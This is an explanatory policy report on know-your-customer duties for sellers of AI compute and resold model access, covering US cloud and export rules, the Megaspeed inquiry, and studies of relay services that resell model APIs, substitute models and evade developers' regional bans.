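| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Told the Commerce Department to write identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Led to the 2024 proposal |
| Commerce proposal (January 2024) | Identity checks, supervision of foreign resellers, reports of large training runs | Apparently never made final |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Identity and purpose of customers able to train the largest models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
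| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Warning signs for cloud companies, alongside worldwide chip licences | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Remote Access Security Act (2025) | Extends export-control law to remote access | Passed by the House only |
| H200 chip rule (January 2026) | Chinese buyers must check who uses the chips remotely | Took effect in January |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | Licence for data centres that supply much compute to Chinese-owned companies | In force, open for comment |

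### The first proposals

President Trump signed the 2021 order on 19 January because foreign hackers were renting American servers, and it had little to do with AI. An attack from a rented server in Virginia looks domestic, and the hacker has often moved to another server by the time investigators obtain the provider's records. The order named foreign resellers as part of the problem because they made it easier to rent a server without being traced. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the department took three years.

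Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would use customer checks to tell the government who was developing the most capable AI models. Providers would verify only customers whose compute use exceeded a threshold, and would report high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim argued that controls on rented compute can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time, while an exporter cannot recall a chip.

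Unlike the broker's identity check, which covers a customer with $50 as well as one with $50 million, the threshold exempts students and small firms. But someone has to notice when a customer crosses it, which is easy if the customer rents all its compute from one provider.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues described four roles for compute providers that go beyond checking customers' identities. Securers protect AI models and the machines that hold them, record keepers document customers and their use of compute, verifiers check customers' activity against the rules, and enforcers act when customers break them. A stockbroker does something like all four, since it keeps customers' shares safe, keeps records on them, watches their trades and can freeze their accounts. The verifier's role transfers least well to GPU resellers, because they don't read their customers' programs the way a broker reads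 orders.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The Department of Commerce published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* on 29 January 2024. The proposal combines customer checks with the reporting of foreign customers who train large models, a task added by the order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It would apply to American sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their own choosing. This would include a GPU reseller but probably not an API reseller, because an API reseller's customers send requests to a finished model and install nothing.

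Each provider would need a written Customer Identification Program, the term that the broker rule also uses. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number;
- the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment;
- the places from which the customer would use the service;
- the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each connection.

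The minimum list omits date of birth and taxpayer number, both of which a broker must obtain. But its last item goes further than anything in the broker's identity check, because it continues to produce information after the account opens. If a customer says it works in Lisbon but its engineers always connect from Tehran, the provider has a reason to ask why. Anyone can disguise an internet address, so addresses that match the customer's stated location prove little.

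The proposal would also require providers to verify customers before opening an account, but a provider could let a customer use the account during verification on terms it set, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

The rule does not apply to an account if the provider establishes that the customer and all its beneficial owners are "US persons". Beneficial owners are again those who own at least 25 per cent of the customer, along with anyone who exercises substantial control over it. If both founders of the Delaware medical imaging company were American and no foreign investor met either test, the provider could treat the company as American and check no further. The exemption makes sense in a rule about foreign hackers, but it leaves a large gap if the aim is to find out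 who is training powerful models, because a dangerous customer may well be American.

### Foreign resellers and exemptions

An American reseller would need its own programme, although it could adopt its supplier's by agreement. American law is harder to enforce against a foreign reseller, so the proposal makes the American supplier responsible for it. The supplier must ensure that the reseller has a written programme that meets the same standard, and must give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. When evidence suggests that the reseller isn't following its programme, the supplier must take steps to close the reseller's account. If the supplier knows that the reseller hasn't fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days.

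Commerce would inspect the suppliers, and the suppliers would supervise the resellers. Suppliers would have to certify each foreign reseller's programme every year and notify Commerce before supplying a new foreign reseller. This would partly answer the objection that nobody supervises GPU resellers.

The supplier would still not know who the end customers were, because it would hold the reseller's written procedures but not its customer files. European market-access rules also leave the names with the intermediary, but they require the provider to be able to tell each hidden customer's orders apart. The Commerce proposal doesn't require the same for computing jobs. The reseller's procedures could be excellent on paper, as those of Pinnacle, the North Carolina broker, were, and the supplier would still have no means of seeing that one customer was behaving oddly.

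It is also unclear how far down the resale chain the duty extends. A foreign reseller that supplies a second foreign reseller would have to verify it as a customer. The American supplier might also be responsible for the second reseller's programme, depending on how broadly Commerce would read a phrase covering suppliers that "enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resale.

The certifications would have produced figures that nobody has for this market. Each provider would have reported how many times verification failed and how many foreign accounts it had not verified, along with when it had opened those accounts, when it planned to close them, and how it would stop the same people from opening new ones. These totals would have been as hard to interpret as the banks', but Commerce could have compared similar providers and inspected the unusual ones.

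Providers could avoid most of the programme. If a provider set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", the Secretary of Commerce could exempt it, or a particular foreign reseller, from the identity checks. The provider would have to list warning signs of abuse, detect them and respond, for instance by contacting the customer or closing the account. The Secretary would also consider whether it cooperated with law enforcement and whether it had joined a consortium that shared and analysed data without exposing customers' identities.

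The exemption rests on the sensible judgement that monitoring customers' behaviour may catch more hackers than checking their passports. The exemption would favour large cloud companies, which already have security teams for this work, although the consortium was meant to lend tools and expertise to smaller ones. A customer that trained a model quietly and paid on time would show few of the warning signs, which mostly indicate fraud or hacking.

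Under the proposal, even exempt companies would have to report large training runs. A provider would have to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would report through their American suppliers. Providers would also have to describe the tools they used to detect such training runs. The proposal left the technical definition of these models to later guidance, so providers could not have known in early 2024 exactly which rentals they would have to report.

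Much of the cost would have come from the reseller clauses. A cloud company with 200 foreign resellers would have to collect and submit 200 certifications a year, and would bear some responsibility for each reseller. It would have reason to drop the smallest resellers, whose business would not cover the cost of this work. Their customers could then turn to a cloud company owned and operated outside the United States, which the proposal would not bind.

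In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, the main basis for the reports on training runs in the Commerce Department's proposed rule. Trump's own 2021 order still supported the rule's identity checks. A database of AI laws that reproduces the text still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and Commerce does not seem to have issued a final version since.

### California's bill

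SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have imposed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly. Unlike the Commerce proposal, these duties would have applied to American and foreign customers alike.

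The bill applied only to very large sellers and buyers. It defined a cluster as having a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixty times what the medical imaging company could perform on its 512 chips in three months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be as dangerous.

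### Renting compute under export law

Export controls forbid certain shipments without a licence, so a company checks its customers to avoid breaking the law. Unlike know-your-customer rules, they don't require a seller to keep a file on everyone it deals with.

For years, US export rules gave cloud companies little reason to ask who their customers were. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to January 2009, when BIS, the US export-control office, advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that nothing crosses a border when a customer abroad logs in to a machine that does not move, provided the customer does not receive controlled software or technology.

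The January 2025 diffusion rule addressed customer checks indirectly. It controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models and, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), added guidance on "red flags", facts that should make a company suspect an illegal export. For a cloud company, the red flag was a foreign-owned customer training a model large enough for its weights to be controlled, because the customer might then take the weights abroad. The regulations still did not cover the rental of compute itself.

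The same rule exempted small orders from licensing, up to a limit for each buyer. An exporter could ship one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s. The exemption would have let a small data centre open without a licence, whoever its customers were.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It also warned that exporters might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew the company would use them to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. Few chip exporters would know a model's eventual purpose.

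In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, on condition that the chips' users are checked. The final recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely, and the application must describe those procedures. The recipient must also limit the cloud services it sells from the machines. The exporter must list the remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

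Oddly, the firm that does the checking is a Chinese buyer, which has no reason of its own to refuse the Chinese customers that Washington worries about. BIS was stricter about the chips than about the KYC procedures. An independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated. For the KYC procedures, the application contains a description and a certification, and BIS promises to confirm the relevant parts by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

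The list of remote users also shows only the customers the buyer expects to have, because it accompanies an application made before the chips leave the United States. A duty like a broker's to keep customer information current would require a new list when the customers changed.

The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access. Lawler told the House that existing controls on physical exports let China reach American technology "through the cloud". ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported in mid-November that the bill had passed the House. BIS acted the same day, without waiting for the Senate.

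### The remote access rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November as section 744.24 of the export regulations. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) calls AI chips "super intelligence" chips throughout, after an executive order changed the government's term. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

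The rule partly keeps the 2009 position, in that renting compute is still not an export in itself. But a sender needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a country, when it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This applies whether the data centre serves the company directly or indirectly, such as through a reseller.

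Export law defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. Suppose a distributor ships 2,000 chips to a new data centre in Malaysia that advertises in Chinese to start-ups in Shenzhen. If the distributor deliberately avoids asking who the customers are, it may well have "knowledge" in the legal sense. Commerce's 2024 proposal used the same definition.

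This is weaker in principle than a broker's duty to learn the essential facts about a customer even when nothing looks wrong. BIS has narrowed the difference by stating that, to comply with the rule, data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The Associated Press described the effect as requiring overseas data centres that serve such companies to identify their end users.

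A customer counts as Chinese if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China. This covers a customer whose parent is a listed company in Beijing, which the 25 per cent test for individual owners would miss. It also covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, whatever the nationality of its staff. The Singapore fund in the example owns 40 per cent of the medical imaging company, more than either founder, but the largest shareholder isn't necessarily a parent. If Chinese investors controlled the fund, the reseller ought to find them through due diligence, even if the licence requirement did not apply.

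The licence requirement starts above 12 million TPP. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,980 multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The 512 chips in the example total about 8.1 million TPP, so the rental would not by itself need a licence even if a Chinese company owned the customer outright. A customer would need fewer chips to pass the threshold if they were more powerful, for example 572 at 21,000 TPP, the ceiling in the January rule.

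The threshold measures capacity at a given time, regardless of how long a customer keeps it. A company that rented 759 H100s for a full year, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform nearly 10²⁵ operations without anyone needing a licence. That is about a tenth of the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

The rule's preamble is also unclear about whose use counts towards the 12 million, referring in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If the data centre must add up use by all its covered customers, a second Chinese-owned company with 512 chips would take the total to 16.2 million and trigger the requirement. If each company counts separately, neither would trigger it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers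 from the rest, and describes the threshold and the method of adding up use as key subjects for comment.

The total includes "linked data centres", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Without this provision, an operator could stay below the limit by putting 500 chips in each of four neighbouring buildings. Buildings that work as one count together, even if their only connection is digital.

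The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre begins to serve covered customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. A seller therefore can't rely on what it knew when it bought the chips. This makes the rule closer to a broker's continuing duty than the 2024 proposal, which would have required only periodic checks of the customer's information.

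BIS gives data centres that served such customers before the rule appeared until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, applying is not enough, and BIS will judge each application individually. Data centres that keep serving these customers without a licence "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main sanction will be losing access to new chips. That could be worse than a fine for a business that must replace its chips every few years.

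The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people online. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, and training a recommender can use the same hardware as training a language model. A data centre that doesn't inspect what its customers run would have to rely on what they say, or on indirect signals such as patterns of power use and network traffic.

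A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, subject to reporting. This part would affect the reseller in the example more than the threshold does, because its data centre is in Malaysia. Unless the data centre's operator is American-owned, new chips for it would need a licence regardless of who its customers are. BIS also threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, which may lead their governments to supervise data centres more closely.

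This is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments and may revise it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the 90-day limit runs out. A data centre operator that objects to how BIS counts compute will therefore probably have to apply for a licence before learning whether the method will change.

BIS wrote the rule for chips and data centres, and its effect on sellers of model access is uncertain. BIS says it wants to prevent the running of advanced models as well as their training. If a Chinese-owned company bought millions of answers a day from a model in a Singapore data centre, somebody would be using chips on its behalf. Commenters could usefully ask whether the data centre would be providing computing power "to or for" that company.

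### One customer, several resellers

A Chinese-owned company that wants 5,120 H100s could rent 512 from each of ten resellers. Together the chips would have about 81 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

If all ten resellers draw on one data centre, the rule should catch the arrangement. None of the data centre's direct customers is Chinese, but its operator has to ask about indirect access. If the resellers are truthful and have identified their customer correctly, they would all name the same company. If the company used a different subsidiary for each contract, the names would not match, and the operator would need to compare the customers' ultimate parents.

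If the ten resellers use ten unconnected data centres, probably nobody would notice. Each data centre supplies 8.1 million TPP to the company and is within the limit if it has no other such customers. Each reseller has a customer of moderate size, and the chip makers see only the data centres. A bank that handled all ten payments might see the pattern, but it would have no reason to report a company for buying computer time.

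The company might connect its ten groups of chips with its own software and run them as one system. The provision on linked data centres seems to concern facilities that their operators have networked, and it isn't obvious that a customer's own connection would count. Training a single model this way would be slow. But BIS also wants to prevent other uses, such as answering users' requests and running many separate experiments, and these would run almost as well across sites because the work divides easily.

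The SEC closed this gap for shares by giving each large trader one identification number to use with every broker. The nearest equivalent for compute is the consortium in the 2024 proposal. Providers would have used it to share data without revealing customers' identities. Membership would have been voluntary, and the consortium was meant to detect hacking. To catch the company buying through ten resellers, it would have had to collect the name of each customer's ultimate parent and the customer's chip count, including from sellers outside the United States.

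### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore business that rents out computing power, drew the most attention to this trade. It was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The Associated Press reports that it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including in Malaysia.

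In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had opened an inquiry into possible export violations in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

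Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers exported through the country to Malaysia. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore police found no offence but gave Huang a warning and barred her from re-entering the country, and that investigations continue.

The central accusation, that Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China, remains unproved. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's office called the company a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned business and asked Commerce to investigate it (*Cotton to Lutnick*, 2025). That December, Bloomberg reported a gap between the hardware Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of its declared data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Smuggling could explain the gap,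 but so could servers waiting in a warehouse or data centres that the company had not declared.

Megaspeed denied the accusation in December 2025. It claimed that reviews over six months by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that the accusations were "thoroughly investigated and debunked", although it had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. But in November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it was examining its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has also promised an audit to account for all its restricted chips, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports.

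Smuggling chips to China was illegal before the November rule, but until then BIS's advice had allowed renting them to Chinese companies from Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Customer checks could have shown Nvidia and the Malaysian data centres who was renting the chips, but finding out whether a particular server had left the building would have required an inspector with a list of serial numbers.

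## Measurements of the market in resold model access

Firms that resell access to a model are harder to count than the servers in a data centre, because a reseller may own little more than a website and some accounts. Researchers have therefore looked for resellers in published code, bought access from them and scanned the internet for their servers. Most of this work concerns relay services, which resell access without authorisation.

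### Seventeen services found through research code

AI researchers often publish the code for their experiments, including the web address to which it sends requests. Zhang and colleagues took the papers accepted by two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 2,113 with public code. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 sent requests to a relay service. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same addresses, found more projects with more addresses, and repeated the search until it turned up nothing new.

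The final sample included 17 relay services and 187 papers that had used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some developers don't sell access to their models.

A service counted as a relay if it sold access on its own credentials, bypassed the developer's regional limits and did not publicly document where it sent requests. This definition excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure and OpenRouter, as well as software that only forwards requests using a customer's own key. Documented channels are normally also run by registered companies that publish terms of service and issue invoices.

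Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services. To count as transparent, a service had to publish a legal entity's name, a registration number, and terms of service or a privacy policy. The researchers treated an undisclosed operator as one of the usual signs of a relay, which partly explains the count of 15. Only four services published any terms or policy, and 15 took payment into a personal account. Four of the 17 have since closed.

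Some relays apparently don't know where some of their model access comes from. One drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled the origin of some as undisclosed. Another, run by a laboratory at a Chinese university, listed the source of some models as unknown. Such a service might be unable to name its upstream provider if a regulator ordered it to.

### Tests of 24 endpoints

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services in late 2025. They requested the same eight models from each, for a total of 24 combinations of service and model, or "endpoints". They sent the same questions to the developers' official APIs for comparison.

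One test fingerprinted the models by sending each endpoint a fixed set of questions and finding the known model whose answers were most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model only loosely. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of those serving the advertised model and missed 5 per cent of the substitutions. At that false-positive rate, testing 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

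Some of the matches are odd, however. Four of the 11 failures pointed to a model that officially costs more than the advertised one, a substitution that would not usually save the seller money. In one of the four, the service charged seven times the advertised model's official price, so it could still have made money. Two services advertised GPT-5, but the fingerprint matched an open model with 9 billion parameters. Both scored within eight percentage points of the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test, which a model that small could hardly do. The fingerprint may have detected a real difference at these endpoints but misidentified the substitute.

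Quality fell most on a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through each of the three services. The fingerprint had identified the right model at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but limited how much it reasoned before answering, which is cheaper. Their scores were almost identical, so the services may have shared a supplier or a setting.

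In this small sample of three resellers, disclosing who ran the business was not associated with honesty about what it sold. The only reseller with a verifiable company registration failed four of its eight fingerprint tests, while one run by an unidentified individual failed two.

### Why other surveys give different figures

BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports a much lower rate of suspected substitution. Over 14 days in April 2026 the company tested 171 reseller endpoints with 625 probe runs. It found at least one sign of substitution at 10 of them, or 5.8 per cent. Only 2 of the 149 endpoints with enough data showed such signs repeatedly.

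A third study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It used questions that the official models usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong, and flagged any reseller whose accuracy differed clearly from the official API's. The study does not name the resellers, so some may be authorised.

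| Study | What it tested | What counted as a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 relay services | The closest fingerprint match was another model | 11 of 24 endpoints, with at least two at each service |
| BazaarLink | 171 reseller endpoints | Several independent signals agreed | 10 of 171, and 2 of 149 repeatedly |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers | Accuracy differed from the official API's | 9 of 20 at first, 6 of them again on a retest |

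Zhang and colleagues count each model at each service separately, while BazaarLink appears to count each reseller's address once, however many models it offers. Counting Zhang and colleagues' results by service would widen the gap between the studies, because all three services they tested had at least two failures.

The samples also differ. Zhang and colleagues chose popular relays that researchers in restricted countries use. Wu and colleagues required an English website and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded many of the services that Chinese customers use. BazaarLink's brief doesn't explain how the company chose its 171 endpoints.

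BazaarLink's test was probably the most likely to miss partial substitution. It averaged fewer than four runs per endpoint, so a reseller that swapped models only some of the time could easily pass. Wu and colleagues ran a more intensive test on a simulated reseller that answered a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests with a cheaper model from the same family, and the test caught the substitution in only 4 per cent of trials. When the cheaper model answered half the requests, the test caught it in 78 per cent.

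BazaarLink checked for false alarms on only six genuine models and found none, but a test with a false-alarm rate of 39 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all six.

BazaarLink also sells access to models, as it discloses in its *llm-api.net probe report*, a review of a single reseller. According to its documentation, the company routes customers' requests itself and charges its own prices. Any bias could run in either direction, since a high rate of substitution would make its competitors look bad and a low one would make the whole trade look respectable. Still, two anomalies in 149 is a surprisingly low figure from a company with a reason to discredit its competitors.

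Accuracy can differ for reasons other than substitution, such as extra instructions that a reseller adds to each request. Of the nine resellers that Wu and colleagues flagged, six were still different 11 to 18 days later, as were two that had not been flagged before. Price did not reliably predict which resellers were flagged. They flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged that price or more, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and accuracy.

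Resellers' bills were also hard to check. For one question, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens (the units of text for which developers charge), while three resellers each reported more than 4,400. Wu and colleagues could compare the count with the account balance at one of the three, and that reseller had charged for the extra tokens. They couldn't tell whether it had added hidden text or miscounted.

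### Prices and layers of sellers

Relay services sell model access far below official prices. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found that they usually charged one yuan for each dollar's worth of official usage, or about 14 cents at seven yuan to the dollar. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, ranked 49 relays by their typical discount, and the ten cheapest were all more than 94 per cent below the official price. One package gave $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or roughly 2 cents on the dollar.

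An honest wholesaler could not sustain these prices. Qian attributes them partly to free credits, discounts for companies and universities, and flat-rate subscriptions that several people share. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, but nobody has measured how many.

Lenhard describes four layers. Merchants sell accounts to "pools", which combine dozens or hundreds of them behind a single connection. Relays buy from the pools, add billing and customer support, and sell to the public. The buyers are mostly developers and small companies, but some want large numbers of answers to train their own models. One operator often runs both a pool and a relay. Some relays also supply smaller resellers, so a request may pass through several businesses, each of which knows only its own supplier and customers.

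A scan by the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days and later more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). They sat on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them. One business may run many servers, so there may be fewer resellers than servers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports, citing an occupant, that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude and similar products.

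Individual relays can be small. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found two whose websites accidentally exposed their user numbers. One had 881 users and the other fewer than 1,000. Okta also found that many sellers ask for no personal information, and that the ones it examined accept cryptocurrency. To the developer, the 881 users of such a relay would look like a handful of ordinary accounts.

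A relay can read everything its customers send and receive. Qian reports claims by several Chinese developers that relays make their real profit from these records, which include programmers' private code and the model's solutions. A company could use them to train its own model. Qian considers it unverified whether operators systematically collect and sell the records, or who buys them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes the practice with less caution, although it relies on Qian's investigation. A relay that keeps these records may have both its customers' payment details and the full text of their requests, a combination that GPU resellers and model developers usually lack.

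### What developers require

Developers control resale mainly by contract. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's business terms of May 2025, which forbid customers to resell or redistribute API keys, and an OpenAI warning that access or resale from unsupported countries may lead to suspension. Anthropic likewise prohibits sales in unsupported regions. The main penalty is losing the account, which is a small loss for a relay with hundreds of other accounts.

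In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to cover ownership. Qian describes the new rule as covering any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China, wherever the customer operates. The rule would catch a Delaware company wholly owned by a listed company in Beijing, which the broker's 25 per cent test for individual owners can miss. But the medical imaging company in the running example would pass Anthropic's test even if Chinese companies owned the whole Singapore fund, because the fund owns only 40 per cent of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes an updated policy, in effect since 12 November 2026, that excludes overseas companies controlled from unsupported areas.

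Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. It asks selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, usually because of how they want to use Claude or because its systems have detected suspicious activity. Unlike a broker's check on every customer, this approach spares most users a check, but it depends on selecting the right accounts. Some users told EconoTimes that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude.

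Under OpenAI's organisation verification, a representative shows government identification, and the organisation can then use some of OpenAI's most advanced models through the API. The company also runs a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, in which verified defenders can use models that refuse fewer security questions. TrustDecision's *The Token Arbitrage Economy* reports that major providers are starting to require identity checks for advanced capabilities more generally.

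Tiered access of this kind resembles a broker's approval levels for options, but a verified customer can pass the model's answers to anyone, a problem that options approval mostly avoids. An account with extra permissions would also be worth more to a relay than an ordinary one, so developers need to watch approved accounts at least as closely as the rest.

### Customers of clouds and aggregators

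When a large cloud company sells a developer's model, the cloud company opens the account and bills the customer, so any identity check falls mainly to it. The developer's ownership rule works for these sales only if the cloud company enforces it.

Access through cloud platforms appears to be a weak point. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports allegations that Ant Financial, ByteDance and other Chinese companies reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. Okta found a relay that told its customers it pooled Amazon cloud accounts with free credits. Another relay's documentation showed a response carrying a Google cloud marker. Okta notified both cloud companies. Google requires new customers to register a payment card, which shows that somebody can pay but gives little information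 about who will use the model.

With an aggregator, whose key the customer uses determines who can check them. BazaarLink, for example, lets customers use either BazaarLink's key or one they have obtained from the developer. Customers who use their own key have an account with the developer, which can check them directly, much as a clearing broker can when it holds a separate account for each customer. If they use the aggregator's key, the developer's customer is the aggregator, and only the aggregator can find out who is behind a request. Both arrangements can be used openly. A rule could allow the aggregator's key for ordinary models and require the customer's for sensitive ones.

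### Banned accounts and mass copying

*Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese article on the history of Claude account bans, reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 appeals.

The total isn't a count of the relay accounts Anthropic finds, because it also includes accounts closed for spam, fraud and other breaches. 袁 mentions a user in China whose account Anthropic closed after more than a year because it believed the user was under 18. The error rate can't be worked out from the number of successful appeals either, since most people with a disposable account would not bother to appeal.

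Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing discloses that about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. 袁 puts this revenue at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. Again, the figure covers more than resale. A developer that earns this much from rule-breakers before it catches them has some reason to be slow in looking for them. Wedbush, the broker that let thousands of anonymous traders use its market access, had a similar incentive. But relays that exploit free credits and flat-rate subscriptions can cost a developer more than they pay, which gives it a reason to find them quickly.

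Counts of accounts used for mass copying are much smaller. In February 2026 Anthropic linked roughly 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If it had banned them all in the half-year, they would be about 0.2 per cent of the half-year total. According to Qian, one proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts in that campaign. In April the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and in September three US security agencies issued a joint warning.

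Qian argues that these warnings misread the market by presenting proxies as a tool that a few laboratories built for copying. Students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers use the same services because they are cheap and available, so a laboratory that bought through them would be hard to pick out. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that catalogues methods of attack, similarly says in *AI Service Proxies* that mixing traffic from many accounts and cloud platforms can hide malicious use.

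The traffic data don't establish whether relays are being used to copy models. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent requests straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1, which Markovic describes as possibly consistent with large-scale automated querying. Team Cymru could not read the requests and did not claim to have found copying. The ratio is weak evidence of copying, since someone copying a model wants its answers, which are the small part of this traffic. Coding assistants also upload far more than they download because they send long files with each request.

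### Relays as unlicensed brokers

Canaccord and Pictet, the brokers fined over low-priced shares, were registered firms that did their checks badly. FINRA could examine them, and they could lose their licences. A relay service is more like someone who takes orders for shares without registering. It has no agreement with the developer and often no public name, so a regulator that required licensed resellers to know their customers would have nobody at the relay to inspect.

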